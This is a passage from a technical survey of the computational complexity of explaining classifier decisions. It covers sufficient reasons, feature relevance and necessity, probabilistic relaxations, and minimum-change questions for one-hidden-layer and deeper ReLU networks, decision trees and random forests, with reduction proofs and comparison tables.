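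The proof needs a small change for real-valued features between 0 and 1. In the four-neuron example, all the neurons are off at x1 = x2 = 1/2, so the network outputs 0 even though the DNF is a tautology. To prevent this, we add max(0, xi) − max(0, 2xi − 1) to the output sum for each feature. This is the distance from xi to the nearer of 0 and 1, so it is 0 on yes/no inputs. Moving a total distance d from the nearest yes/no input lowers the neuron of a term that is true there by at most d, and the new neurons add d back. A tautology therefore gives a sum of at least 1 everywhere, so checking is coNP-hard for real inputs too.

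### Finding a minimal reason

The deletion procedure finds a minimal reason with n checks, each of which may now be slow. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) proves, by a reduction from satisfiability, that no method can be fast on every network unless P = NP.

The reduction takes a CNF and adds an extra feature and a clause that is true when at least one feature is 0. The input is all ones, which makes the new clause false, so the output is 0. If the original CNF is unsatisfiable, the output is 0 on every input and the only minimal reason is the empty set. If it is satisfiable, a satisfying assignment with the extra feature set to 0 gives the output 1, so the empty set is not sufficient. An algorithm that returns even one minimal reason would therefore decide satisfiability.

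Recognising a minimal reason is slightly harder than checking sufficiency, because it also requires showing that no feature can be dropped. Given two CNFs A and B and a new feature z, the formula "(z and not A) or (not z and not B)" expands to a DNF. On an input with z = 1 and output 1, the set {z} is sufficient exactly when A is unsatisfiable. In that case, the empty set is insufficient exactly when B is satisfiable. So {z} is a minimal reason exactly when A is unsatisfiable and B is satisfiable. Recognising a minimal reason is complete for DP, the class of problems that combine one NP question and one coNP question in this way.

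### Finding a minimum reason

For the minimum-size question, Barceló and colleagues start from the shortest implicant core problem, which Umans had shown to be Σ2p-complete. An implicant of a formula is a set of feature values that makes the formula true whatever values the other features take. The input is a DNF, an implicant X of it and a number k, and the task is to decide whether some k or fewer of the values in X already form an implicant.

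A sufficient reason for an output of 1 is an implicant that agrees with the input. An obvious reduction would build the network for the DNF, pick an input that agrees with X and ask for a reason with at most k features. This fails because the reason may use features outside X. Consider the DNF

(x1 and x2 and y) or (x3 and x4 and not y)

with X setting x1, x2, x3 and x4 to 1, and k = 3. No three of the values in X are an implicant, so the right answer is no. But if the input has y = 1, then {x1, x2, y} is a sufficient reason with three features, and if it has y = 0, then {x3, x4, y} is. Both choices of input give the wrong answer.

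Barceló and colleagues ensure that features outside X cannot help a reason with at most k features. They replace each of these features with k + 1 copies, make k + 1 versions of the DNF that each use a different copy, and join the versions with AND. A reason with at most k features cannot fix copies in every version, so there is at least one version that its features from X must make true by themselves. Those features therefore form an implicant of the original DNF. Conversely, an implicant that uses only features from X makes every version true.

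The new formula is an AND of ORs of ANDs, which is no longer a DNF. Translated gate by gate with the paper's general method, it takes six hidden layers, because each OR becomes a combination of NOT and AND gates with a layer for each step. Merging the gates reduces this to two:

1. The first hidden layer has one neuron for each term of each version.
2. The second has one neuron for each version, max(0, 1 − the sum of its terms), which is on when the version is false.
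3. The output neuron gives 1 if the whole second layer is off.

A different way of copying brings the number down to one. We replace each outside feature y with the AND of k + 1 new features, all set to 1 in the input. A reason with at most k features leaves at least one of these free, so the AND is 1 if all the free ones are 1, and 0 if any of them is 0. The completions therefore include every combination of values for the outside features, so the features from X must guarantee the output on their own.

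The result is still a DNF. Where a term contains y, we write in the k + 1 new features. Where a term contains "not y", we split it into k + 1 terms, each with one of the new features negated. The example becomes

(x1 and x2 and y1 and y2 and y3 and y4) or (x3 and x4 and not y1) or … or (x3 and x4 and not y4),

which needs five hidden neurons. On the all-ones input its minimum reason is {x1, x2, x3, x4}, so the answer for k = 3 is correctly no.

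A term with several negated outside features splits once for each of them, which could make the formula exponentially long. Dick and Umans (2009), in *Improved inapproximability factors for some Σp2 minimization problems*, point out that the hard DNFs have a constant number of literals per term, so the growth is polynomial. The minimum-size question is therefore Σ2p-complete for networks with one hidden layer. Dick and Umans also report that shortest implicant core is Σ2p-hard to approximate within a factor of n^(1−ε), for any ε > 0. If we use as many copies as X has values, the minimum reason is as long as the shortest implicant inside X. Approximating the minimum reason is therefore hard too, but the exponent is smaller because the network is larger than the original DNF.

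Requiring an implicant to agree with one particular input makes a large difference here. Suppose a DNF with m terms has an implicant of k values that need not agree with any input. Once we fix those values, the terms together cover every completion, so at least one term covers a fraction of 1/m or more. That term has at most log2 m literals on free features, so its total length is at most k + log2 m. With 1,000 terms, picking the shortest term therefore gives an implicant at most 9 values longer than the shortest possible. *On the Complexity and Inapproximability of Shortest Implicant Problems* (Umans, 1999) shows that this unrestricted problem is complete for a class that allows only about log² n bits of guessing. The shortcut fails for sufficient reasons because the shortest term may conflict with the input.

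### How much harder this is than for a tree

| Task | Decision tree | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Check that a set is sufficient | linear time | coNP-complete |
| Recognise a minimal reason | polynomial time | DP-complete |
| Find a minimal reason | polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Decide whether a reason with at most k features exists | NP-complete | Σ2p-complete |

With a solver that answered any NP question instantly, we could settle the minimum-size question for a tree in one call. For a network, we could not in general translate the question into a single call of polynomial size unless Σ2p equals NP. We can also check in linear time whether a list of k features is sufficient for a tree's decision, but this check may be infeasible for a network.

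Checking and finding sufficient reasons have the same complexity for networks with one hidden layer as for networks of unlimited depth, so the complexity of these questions does not distinguish shallow networks from deep ones. The depth theorem of Barceló and colleagues is about a different question.

A decision tree converts easily to a network with one hidden layer. Each path to a positive leaf (one labelled 1) is a term, so the network needs one hidden neuron per positive leaf. The two hidden neurons for f correspond to the two positive leaves of its tree.

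Networks built this way remain easy to check, because each input reaches only one leaf, so at most one neuron is on. A term that contradicts the fixed features covers no completions, and any other term with j literals on free features covers a fraction 2^−j of them. The terms never overlap, so we can add these fractions, and the fixed features guarantee output 1 exactly when the sum is 1. For f with x2 = x3 = 1 fixed, each neuron covers half the completions, so the total is 1. With x1 = x3 = 1 fixed, the first neuron covers half and the second covers none, so the total is 1/2. In a general DNF, terms can overlap, so adding the fractions may count the same completion several times.

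Converting a network to a decision tree can make it much larger. Consider (x1 and x2) or (x3 and x4) or … or (x39 and x40), which has 20 terms and so needs 20 hidden neurons. There are 2^20 inputs in which each pair contains exactly one 1, and the output is 0 on all of them. Suppose two of these inputs reached the same leaf of a tree. They differ on both features of at least one pair, so the path to that leaf cannot have tested either feature. Setting both features to 1 would then lead to the same leaf, although the output should now be 1. Each of these inputs therefore needs its own leaf, so the tree has at least 2^20 = 1,048,576 leaves.

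Measuring running time against model size favours the larger model, as it did in the comparison of trees with perceptrons. In this example the network is also easy to explain. The formula contains no negations, so to check a reason for output 1 we set every free feature to 0 and run the network once. That takes a few dozen additions, while the linear-time check on the tree may visit hundreds of thousands of leaves. A tree is never much smaller than the smallest equivalent network, because any small tree can be converted into a small network.

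Description length is only part of the explanation, though. In the coNP-completeness proof, the networks for which the answer is yes compute a constant function, which a tree can represent with a single leaf. These networks are hard to check because it is hard to tell from their weights that the function is constant. Finding the equivalent single-leaf tree would show this, but that is at least as hard as the check.

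In practice, people also limit the size of the trees they train. A small tree's explanations are easy to compute, but the tree may be less accurate than a network. A fairer comparison would use models of equal accuracy and include the computation needed to build them. The definition used by Barceló and colleagues does neither, and they acknowledge that a worst-case analysis may miss the parameters that determine how hard a model is to explain in practice.

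### The nine-query comparison

Audemard and colleagues compare classifiers on nine tasks. They illustrate the tasks with a classifier that recognises common hollyhocks from four yes/no features and is equivalent to "x1 and (x2 or (x3 and x4))". The answers below use 1111 for tasks that need an input.

| Task | Answer in the example |
|---|---|
| Change 1s to 0s to get the fewest 1s without changing the decision | 1100 |
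| Find one minimal sufficient reason | {x1, x2} |
| List the nearest inputs with the other output | 0111 |
| Count the inputs with output 0 | 11 |
| List the inputs with output 0 | 0111 and 10 others |
| Decide whether every input with output 1 has x1 = 1 | yes |
| Decide whether x2 never affects the output | no |
| Decide whether raising x2 never changes the output from 1 to 0 | yes |
| Find the greatest distance from 1111 to an input with output 1 | 2 |

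All nine tasks are tractable for decision trees (for listing tasks, this means polynomial time between one answer and the next). None of the nine is tractable for DNFs, decision lists, random forests, boosted trees, multilayer perceptrons or binarized networks unless P = NP. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* proves that for random forests, which take a majority vote of trees, checking a reason is coNP-complete and the minimum-size question is Σ2p-complete. Both results match those for networks with one hidden layer.

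The proofs reduce satisfiability to each task for a classifier written as a CNF, then convert the CNF to the other kinds of model. Audemard and colleagues' multilayer perceptron has a single hidden layer with one neuron per clause. Its neurons use step functions, but the ReLU network for a CNF described above works equally well, so all nine tasks are hard even with one hidden layer.

The weights in a binarized network are all 1 or −1, so a neuron cannot ignore a feature by giving it weight 0. Audemard and colleagues therefore feed each feature into the network twice, and a neuron ignores the feature by giving the two copies opposite weights, which cancel. This works only if the copies always have the same value, so the check has to treat them as one feature. With that convention, all nine tasks are also hard for binarized networks with one hidden layer.

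The nine-to-zero score depends partly on which tasks are listed. Finding a minimum sufficient reason, which is NP-hard for trees, is not one of them. The first task resembles it but minimises the number of 1s in a complete input instead of the number of fixed features. The comparison also excludes models that cannot represent every Boolean function, such as perceptrons. Audemard and colleagues recommend studying less expressive classes, since models that people can train on a reasonable amount of data cannot represent every function.

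### Whether a probabilistic guarantee is easier

The probabilistic relaxation described earlier requires only a fraction δ of the completions to keep the output. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, call a set of features that meets this condition δ-relevant. When δ = 3/4, x3 alone is a shorter reason for f on 111.

These shorter reasons can also be uninformative. If all 40 features of the 20-term example are fair coin flips, the output is 1 with probability 1 − (3/4)^20, or about 99.7%. With δ = 0.99, the empty set is therefore a valid explanation for every output of 1, even though the function is not constant.

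Wäldchen and colleagues prove that deciding exactly whether a δ-relevant set of at most k features exists is NP^PP-complete for classifiers given as Boolean circuits, when δ is at least 1/2 and less than 1. Because NP^PP contains Σ2p, this is at least as hard as the same problem for ordinary sufficient reasons, and possibly harder. A single bad completion refutes an ordinary sufficient reason, but refuting a δ-relevant set may require counting the bad completions, because the true fraction can be extremely close to δ.

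Checking becomes easy if we do not care about such close calls, so that a checker only has to accept sets that are δ-relevant and reject those that are not (δ − γ)-relevant. Wäldchen and colleagues draw 2 ln(3)/γ² random completions, rounded up, and accept the set if at least a fraction δ − γ/2 of them keep the output the same. This gives the right answer with probability at least 2/3. For γ = 0.1 it takes 220 runs of the network, and about 2,800 runs reduce the chance of error to one in a million. These numbers do not depend on the number of features or on the depth or size of the network.

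Finding a small set remains hard even with this tolerance. The set of all d features is always valid, and it is at most d times as large as the smallest valid set. Wäldchen and colleagues show that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, for any α > 0, unless P = NP.

The proof starts from a satisfiability problem and replaces each variable with the AND of q new features, all set to 1 in the input. Fixing all q features makes the variable 1. Leaving them free makes it 0 with probability 1 − 2^−q, so choosing which features to fix is almost like assigning values to the variables. With 100 variables and δ = 0.9, q = 10 is enough. The classifier also outputs 1 whenever a long list of extra features are all 1, as they are in the given input. If the formula is satisfiable, a small set of features is δ-relevant. If it is unsatisfiable, every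 δ-relevant set contains nearly all the extra features, and the list can be made long enough for the difference in set size to be as large as the theorem requires.

Although the theorem is about general circuits, its proof also works with one hidden layer. We can start from a CNF with three literals per clause, for which satisfiability is still NP-complete. After the replacement, multiplying out each clause gives at most q³ clauses. Adding the option of the extra features multiplies this count by the number of extra features. The resulting CNF has polynomial size, and one hidden layer can represent it with one neuron per clause.

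For a decision tree, we can compute the fraction exactly by adding up the shares of completions that reach each leaf, so checking needs no sampling. Finding a minimal probabilistic reason is still NP-hard. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) gives a polynomial-time algorithm whose δ-relevant sets are not guaranteed to be minimal but usually were in the experiments. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) instead relaxes the definition, so that minimal sets can be computed in polynomial time for trees.

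## One hidden layer: deciding whether a feature is relevant

For networks with one hidden layer, deciding whether a feature is relevant is Σ2p-complete, like the minimum-size question. Deciding whether a feature is necessary, meaning that it belongs to every minimal sufficient reason, is much easier and takes polynomial time. Deciding whether a feature affects the output on at least one input is NP-complete, so it is easier than deciding relevance for one particular input.

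### Testing necessity

A feature is necessary exactly when all the other features together are not sufficient, that is, when changing it alone can change the output. One sufficiency check therefore decides whether a feature is necessary.

Testing whether a yes/no feature is necessary takes one extra run of the network, whatever its depth, because the test leaves only that feature free and there are only two completions to try. Bassan and colleagues use this to show that necessity is in P for multilayer perceptrons. The general result of Huang and colleagues (2022) only places necessity in NP for networks, because checking an explanation is in coNP. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (Capdevielle and Cifuentes, 2025) extends the test to features with any small number of values.

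With one hidden layer, we can test a real-valued feature quickly even though it has infinitely many values. As that feature alone varies across its range, each hidden neuron switches on or off at most once. The output sum is linear between these switching points, so its highest and lowest values occur at switching points or at the ends of the range. Checking these points takes at most m + 2 runs for a network with m hidden neurons. In the earlier |2x − 1| example, both neurons switch at x = 1/2, so we test 0, 1/2 and 1. The output is 0 at 1/2, so x is necessary for the output of 1 at x = 1, although it was not necessary when the input was yes/no.

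Some decisions have no necessary features. Huang and colleagues give the example of a classifier that outputs 1 when at least two of x1, x2 and x3 are 1, and ignores x4. On the input 1111, changing any one feature leaves the output at 1, so the necessity test gives the same result for all four features. But x1, x2 and x3 are relevant, because any two of them form a minimal sufficient reason, while x4 is irrelevant.

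### What proves that a feature is relevant

Under the earlier test, we can prove that a feature t is relevant by guessing a sufficient set S that contains t and a completion of S \ {t} that gives the wrong output. Only the sufficiency of S is then hard to verify, so relevance is in Σ2p.

We can also guess a single input w instead of a set. The feature t is relevant to the decision on an input x exactly when some w meets two conditions:

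- Flipping t in w changes the output.
- The features on which w agrees with x include t and form a sufficient reason for x.

To find w from S, we start with a completion of S without t that gives the wrong output. Its value of t must differ from x's, because otherwise it would be a completion of S and give the right output. Flipping t back gives w, which agrees with x on all of S, so the features on which w and x agree are sufficient. Conversely, if w meets both conditions, the features on which it agrees with x are sufficient, but removing t makes them insufficient.

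The table applies both tests to f, which outputs x2 if x1 is 1 and x3 otherwise.

| Input | Feature | Output after flipping it alone | Necessary | An input w that proves relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | x1 | 1 | no | 110, which agrees on {x1, x2} |
| 111 | x2 | 0 | yes | 111 |
| 111 | x3 | 1 | no | 011, which agrees on {x2, x3} |
| 110 | x1 | 0 | yes | 110 |
| 110 | x2 | 0 | yes | 110 |
| 110 | x3 | 1 | no | none |

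For the input 110, the only candidates for x3 are 000 and 010, where x3 is 0 and flipping it changes the output. But f outputs 0 on both, so the feature values they share with 110 cannot guarantee an output of 1.

### Why relevance is Σ2p-hard

Huang and colleagues (2021) sketch a hardness proof for DNFs that starts from minimal unsatisfiable subsets, which are sets of clauses that can't all be true together but can once any one clause is removed. Deciding whether a given clause belongs to such a subset is Σ2p-hard. The reduction gives each clause a selector feature and a DNF term that is true when the selector is 1 and the clause is false. Fixing only the selectors guarantees an output of 1 exactly when the selected clauses are unsatisfiable.

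This works if explanations can contain only selectors, but it can fail if the variables in the clauses are features too. For example, if the clauses are "x", "not x" and "x or y", the first two contradict each other, so "x or y" is in no minimal unsatisfiable subset and its selector should not be relevant. But when all selectors are 1 and x = y = 0, that selector, x and y form a minimal sufficient reason, since together they make the term for "x or y" true. The selector is therefore relevant.

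A different reduction avoids the problem. It starts from the standard Σ2p-complete question of whether there are values for variables y1, …, yp that make a DNF ψ true for all values of z1, …, zm. Each yi becomes two features, ai and bi, each zk stays a feature, and we add a switch r and a target t. The classifier outputs 1 if at least one of these conditions holds:

1. For some i, ai and bi are both 1.
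2. r is 0 and ψ is true, with "not bi" written for yi and "not ai" written for "not yi".
3. r is 1 and some zk is 0.
4. r, t and every zk are all 1.

On the input, every ai, every bi and t are 1, while r and every zk are 0. The output is 1.

Suppose t is relevant, and let S be a sufficient reason that fails without t. Only condition 4 mentions t, so t can change the output only when r and every zk are 1. These features are 0 in the input, so S must leave them all free. S also cannot contain both ai and bi, because condition 1 would then always hold and t would not matter. S therefore determines a choice of values for the y variables, where yi is 1 if S contains ai, 0 if it contains bi, and either value if it contains neither. If we set r to 0 and match each pair to this choice, so that exactly one of ai and bi is 1, only condition 2 can still hold, so ψ must be true for all values of the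 z variables.

Conversely, suppose some values of the y variables make ψ true for every z. We fix t and the matching feature from each pair. If both features in some pair are 1, condition 1 holds. Otherwise, condition 2 holds when r is 0, and condition 3 or 4 holds when r is 1. These features are therefore sufficient. They are not sufficient without t, because setting t and the other feature in each pair to 0, and r and every zk to 1, gives the output 0.

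With one y and one z, the two formulas below give opposite answers.

| ψ | Does some y work for every z? | Minimal sufficient reasons | Is t relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| y or z | yes, y = 1 | {a, b}, {a, z}, {a, r}, {a, t} | yes |
| y equals z | no | {a, b}, {b, z} | no |

The classifier is a DNF, because we can write condition 2 by adding "not r" to each term of ψ. A network with one hidden layer and one hidden neuron per term can therefore compute it, and both formulas in the table need five hidden neurons. Relevance depends only on the function a model computes, so t is relevant for the network exactly when it is relevant for the DNF. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) uses the same argument to extend the DNF result to neural networks, random forests and boosted trees.

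The weights from features to hidden neurons are all 1, −1 or 0. Rounding the weights made relevance easy to decide for a perceptron, but it does not help here.

### Networks for which relevance is easier

The proof uses an input with output 1. When a DNF network outputs 0, deciding relevance takes polynomial time, as checking does. For each term, the features whose input values contradict it form a set that works like a conflict set of a decision tree. A feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to a set that contains no smaller set of this kind. For f on 100, the sets are {x2} and {x1, x3}, so all three features are relevant.

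An auditor might also ask whether several features, such as gender and age, can appear in the same minimal reason. For decision trees, Capdevielle and Cifuentes show that deciding this is NP-complete when the list of features can be any length, but takes polynomial time when the length is fixed. Their algorithm picks a conflict set for each listed feature that only that feature will hit, and tries all combinations of picks. It works equally well on the conflict sets for a DNF network that outputs 0.

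Huang and Marques-Silva (2022) proved in *On Deciding Feature Membership in Explanations of SDD & Related Classifiers* that deciding relevance is in NP if a computer can find one minimal reason in polynomial time. This covers networks that compute monotone functions, where raising a feature from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. For these networks, one run of the network is enough to check a reason, as in the earlier 20-term example.

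Relevance can still be NP-complete for a monotone function. Huang and colleagues (2022) prove this by turning a CNF formula into a classifier with two features for each variable, one for "x" and one for "not x", plus a target feature. The classifier outputs 1 if both features for some variable are 1, or if the target is 1 and every clause contains a literal whose feature is 1. On the all-ones input, the target is relevant exactly when the formula is satisfiable, meaning that we can pick literals that satisfy every clause without contradicting each other.

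One hidden layer can compute this classifier. If s of a clause's literals have their features set to 1, then max(0, s) − max(0, s − 1) is 1 when the clause is satisfied and 0 otherwise. The output neuron adds these values for all m clauses to the target feature and compares the total with m + 1. For each variable, another neuron adds m + 1 to the total if both of the variable's features are 1. Deciding relevance is therefore NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer, small weights and monotone outputs, even though checking a reason takes only one run of the network.

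### One input compared with all inputs

Bassan and colleagues (2024) compare questions about one decision with questions about the model as a whole. In the global versions, a set of features must be a sufficient reason on every input, a redundant feature must be irrelevant on every input, and a necessary feature must be necessary on every input. Global counting measures the fraction of all pairs of an input and a completion for which the output stays the same.

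| Question | Perceptron: one input | Perceptron: all inputs | Decision tree: one input | Decision tree: all inputs | MLP: one input | MLP: all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | in P | coNP-complete | in P | in P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Minimum size | in P | coNP-complete | NP-complete | in P | Σ2p-complete | coNP-complete |
| Redundancy | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | in P | in P | Π2p-complete | coNP-complete |
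| Necessity | in P | in P | in P | in P | in P | coNP-complete |
| Counting | #P-complete | #P-complete | in P | in P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Redundancy is the complement of relevance, and Π2p contains the complements of the problems in Σ2p. Bassan and colleagues state their results for FBDDs, but the tree columns are for decision trees.

For networks, redundancy is easier to decide for all inputs than for one. To show that t is relevant to a particular decision, we need an input w where flipping t changes the output and where the features on which w agrees with the original input are sufficient. Verifying sufficiency means considering every completion. To show that t is relevant to some decision, any w where flipping t changes the output is enough, because t is necessary on w. For example, x3 is irrelevant to the decision of f on 110 but necessary on 001, so it is not globally redundant.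 Running the network on 001 and 000 is enough to confirm that x3 is not globally redundant.

The minimum-size question becomes easier for the same reason. The only minimal global sufficient reason contains every feature that affects the output on some input. To prove that k features are not enough, we can therefore list k + 1 features and, for each one, an input where flipping that feature changes the output. A neural network verifier can find the whole set with one call per feature.

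Necessity becomes harder to decide because we no longer test a single given input. A feature is globally necessary only if flipping it always flips the output, as is true of every feature in the parity network. To prove hardness, Bassan and colleagues combine a formula with a new feature using AND. The new feature is globally necessary exactly when the formula is a tautology. If the formula is a DNF, we can add the new feature to each term, so the result also holds for networks with one hidden layer.

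Bassan and colleagues observe that hidden layers make checking, minimum size and redundancy harder when explaining one input, but not when explaining all inputs at once. This holds only if the perceptron can have large weights. Its global problems are then hard because deciding whether some input brings the weighted sum close enough to the threshold for the free features to push it across is again a subset-sum problem. With small integer weights, a table of achievable sums solves this in polynomial time. One hidden layer stays hard even with small weights, because if we add a clause containing only t to a CNF, the output depends on t exactly when the original CNF is satisfiable.

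### Measuring how often a feature matters

Capdevielle and Cifuentes call a feature useful if it affects the output on at least one input, and score it by the number of inputs on which it does. For the hollyhock classifier "x1 and (x2 or (x3 and x4))", the scores out of 16 inputs are 10 for x1, 6 for x2, and 2 each for x3 and x4. Their algorithm computes the scores for a decision tree in quadratic time, and on three datasets the rankings were consistent with those of other scoring methods.

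For a network, sampling can quickly find features that matter often. x3 matters on only an eighth of inputs, but flipping it in 100 random inputs would have less than a one in 500,000 chance of missing its effect. Sampling is unlikely to find a feature that matters on only a few inputs out of 2^100, and proving that a feature never matters may require an exhaustive search.

A global sufficient reason must include even these rarely useful features, so it often contains nearly every feature. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues relax the definition by averaging over inputs. They draw a random input, keep its values for the chosen features and redraw the others. The average probability that the output stays the same must be at least δ.

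This average never falls when we fix more features. On 111, fixing x1 after x3 lowers the probability for f from 3/4 to 1/2, but it raises the average over all inputs from 5/8 to 3/4. Suppose that, given the fixed features, the output is 1 with probability p. Two random completions then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Fixing another feature replaces p with values that average to p, and because this expression curves upward, the average agreement cannot fall.

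The deletion procedure therefore works again. Bassan and colleagues show that it finds a minimal global probabilistic reason for a decision tree in polynomial time, although the same task for a single input is NP-hard. The procedure also takes polynomial time for neural networks if the inputs come from a fixed dataset, but the guarantee covers only the records in that dataset.

### Conditions that a whole class must meet

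*On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* (Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro, 2025) uses "global necessary reason" with another meaning: a condition that every input with a given output satisfies, such as "the applicant is male" for every approved loan. A condition can combine several requirements, each of which fixes the value of one feature or requires two features to be equal or different. For the hollyhock classifier, the strongest condition for output 1 is x1 = 1.

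These conditions can miss features that matter. The only conditions of this kind that hold for all inputs on which f outputs 1 are trivial ones that every input meets. Yet every feature of f is necessary on some input. So an auditor who finds no condition that mentions gender cannot conclude that gender never affects a decision.

For multilayer perceptrons, Calautti and colleagues show that checking a condition is coNP-complete and that recognising a strongest one is DP-complete. Checking is hard because it can require deciding whether any input gives output 1, which is already hard with one hidden layer. Finding a strongest condition takes only a polynomial number of checks, because n features allow about n² different requirements and we can test each one separately.

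## Adding hidden layers

All three questions about sufficient reasons have the same complexity for networks with one hidden layer as for networks with a hundred. Depth does affect the complexity of a related problem, finding the fewest features we must change to flip the decision, but only when the number of changes is a parameter. The best-known theorem about this effect depends on an unproven assumption.

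### Why the classes do not change

The earlier upper bounds only require that running the network takes polynomial time. A run takes about one multiplication per weight, however many layers the network has. The length of the numbers inside the network grows only linearly with depth, because each layer multiplies a value by one weight. With 1,000 neurons per layer and 32-bit integer weights, each layer adds at most about 42 bits, so after 100 layers the longest value has around 4,200 bits. Therefore, at every depth, checking is in coNP, and minimum size and relevance are in Σ2p.

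Hardness results for networks with one hidden layer also hold for deeper networks. A hidden neuron's output h is never negative, so a neuron in the next layer can copy it as max(0, h). We can therefore add any number of copying layers to a network with one hidden layer without changing the function it computes.

| Question | No hidden layers | One or more hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | in P | coNP-complete |
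| Minimum size | in P | Σ2p-complete |
| Relevance | NP-complete, in P for small integer weights | Σ2p-complete |
| Fewest changes | in P | NP-complete |
| Counting completions, within a small percentage | in P | not in P unless P = NP |

Exact counting is #P-complete in both columns, but the last row shows a difference in approximate counting. Barceló and colleagues show that for a perceptron, a polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the number of completions with output 1 to within any chosen percentage. A network with one hidden layer can compute a CNF, in which case the count is 0 exactly when the CNF is unsatisfiable. Even an estimate that is off by 50% would distinguish 0 from a positive count, and so decide satisfiability.

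Depth can also change how large a network has to be, which these classes do not measure. A network with one hidden layer can compute the parity of 1,024 features by adding them up and using 1,024 neurons to make the output alternate as the sum s rises. A deeper network can instead halve the range of s at each layer without changing whether s is odd or even. In the first layer, two neurons compute s − 2 max(0, s − 512), which leaves s unchanged up to 512 and replaces it with 1,024 − s above that. Ten such layers, with 20 neurons in total, reduce s to 0 or 1. Both networks compute the same function, so they have the same sufficient reasons, but an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the network must finish much sooner on the smaller one.

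### The fewest changes that flip a decision

The minimum-change question is whether changing at most k features of a given input can flip the output. Barceló and colleagues illustrate it with a journal that accepts or rejects papers automatically. "Improve the motivation and delete two formulas, and we will accept it" describes a change, while "It has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11pt" gives a sufficient reason for the rejection.

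The hitting sets described earlier link the two kinds of explanation. A set of features is a sufficient reason exactly when it contains at least one feature from every flipping set. Likewise, the smallest flipping set is the smallest set that contains at least one feature from every sufficient reason.

This gives a bound. Suppose there are n features, at least c changes are needed to flip the output, and a minimum sufficient reason has s features. Fixing any n − c + 1 features leaves only c − 1 free, which is too few to flip the output, so s + c is at most n + 1. Two functions that reach this bound are very different to explain:

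| Function and input | Fewest changes | Minimum sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|
| Parity, any input | 1 | n features |
| OR of n features, all ones | n | 1 feature |
| f on 111 | 1 | 2 features |

In general, the fewest input changes that alter a network's decision give only an upper limit on the size of a minimum sufficient reason. The two problems are also in different complexity classes. Minimum change is in NP because a single input can prove that k changes are enough, while a proposed sufficient reason must guarantee the same decision for every setting of the remaining features.

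Barceló and colleagues prove NP-hardness by reduction from vertex cover. One hidden layer is enough for their reduction if each node of the graph is a feature and each edge uv is a hidden neuron max(0, 1 − xu − xv). This neuron is on when xu and xv are both 0, and the network outputs 1 when every hidden neuron is off. Starting from the all-zeros input, the sets of features that flip the output when changed to 1 are exactly the vertex covers.

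Vertex cover is fixed-parameter tractable, however, because the branching search described for shallow decision trees tries only two nodes per edge, giving at most 2^k branches. To show that a small k does not make minimum change tractable, we need a harder graph problem, such as dominating set, where every node must be chosen or have a chosen neighbour. We can use one hidden neuron per node, which is on when that node and all its neighbours are 0. Finding a dominating set of size k is W[2]-complete, so minimum change is W[2]-hard with one hidden layer.

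Adding hidden layers raises this lower bound. *W-Hierarchies Defined by Symmetric Gates* (Fellows, Flum and colleagues, 2008) recalls that for even t, a complete problem for W[t] is to find k inputs that satisfy a circuit of t alternating levels of ANDs and ORs, with an AND at the top and no negations. Such a circuit can be rewritten as t levels of NOR gates, each of which outputs 1 when all its inputs are 0. For example, "(a or b) and (c or d)" is the NOR of NOR(a, b) and NOR(c, d). A ReLU neuron computes NOR as max(0, 1 − the sum of its inputs), and the output neuron can serve as the top gate. Minimum change is therefore W[4]-hard with three hidden layers and W[6]-hard with five.

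### Circuits of majority gates

To prove that deep networks are harder to explain, we need an upper bound for shallow networks as well as rising lower bounds, because shallow networks might be just as hard. AND and OR gates are a poor fit for that upper bound because a neuron compares a weighted sum with a threshold, which one large AND or OR gate cannot do. *Parameterized Algorithmics for Computational Social Choice* (2014) describes the same obstacle for voting problems that ask whether a majority of voters accepts a proposal.

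A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. *A purely democratic characterization of W[1]* (Fellows, Hermelin and colleagues, 2008) uses circuits made only of these gates to define a second hierarchy, now written W(Maj). W(Maj)[t] is defined like W[t], except that the circuit that must output 1 with exactly k of its inputs set to 1 is a majority circuit. No path through this circuit may contain more than t large gates, which are gates with no fixed limit on their number of inputs.

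Several wires may run from one gate to another, so an input can have more than one vote. That is enough to build the usual logic gates:

- For an OR of m inputs, we add m wires from an input that is always 1. The gate then has 2m votes, and one more 1 gives a majority.
- For an AND of m inputs, we give each input k + 1 votes and add m(k + 1) − 1 spare inputs with one vote each. If any of the m inputs is 0, the k ones available elsewhere cannot make up for its missing votes.
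- For NOT, we use the fact that exactly k inputs are 1. Suppose there are 10 inputs and k = 3. We connect the nine inputs other than xi to a gate, along with five wires that always carry 1. If xi is 0, the gate receives 3 + 5 = 8 votes out of 14, which is a majority. If xi is 1, it receives only 7, which is not.

Having to cover only a majority of the edges, rather than all of them, can make an easy problem hard. Choosing k nodes that cover all the edges of a graph is fixed-parameter tractable, but Fellows, Flum and colleagues prove that choosing k nodes that cover more than half of the edges is W[1]-complete. To encode this second problem in the vertex cover network above, we only need to change the output neuron so that it gives 1 when fewer than half of the hidden neurons are on.

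They also prove that W(Maj)[t] contains W[t] at every level and that the two hierarchies have the same first level. They conjecture that W(Maj)[t] is larger than W[t] for t above 1. This means W[6] might fit inside a low level of the majority hierarchy, so the W[4] and W[6] lower bounds cannot be compared directly with an upper bound in W(Maj).

### The depth theorem

Barceló and colleagues place minimum change in the W(Maj) hierarchy, with the number of changes k as the parameter. They prove that for every t ≥ 1, the problem for networks with 3t + 2 hidden layers is W(Maj)[t]-hard and belongs to W(Maj)[3t + 7]. (They count the output layer, so they write 3t + 3 layers.) The weights and biases can have only about as many digits as the number of neurons, so their values are polynomial in the size of the network.

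| t | Hidden layers | Hard for | Contained in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | W(Maj)[1] | W(Maj)[10] |
| 2 | 8 | W(Maj)[2] | W(Maj)[13] |
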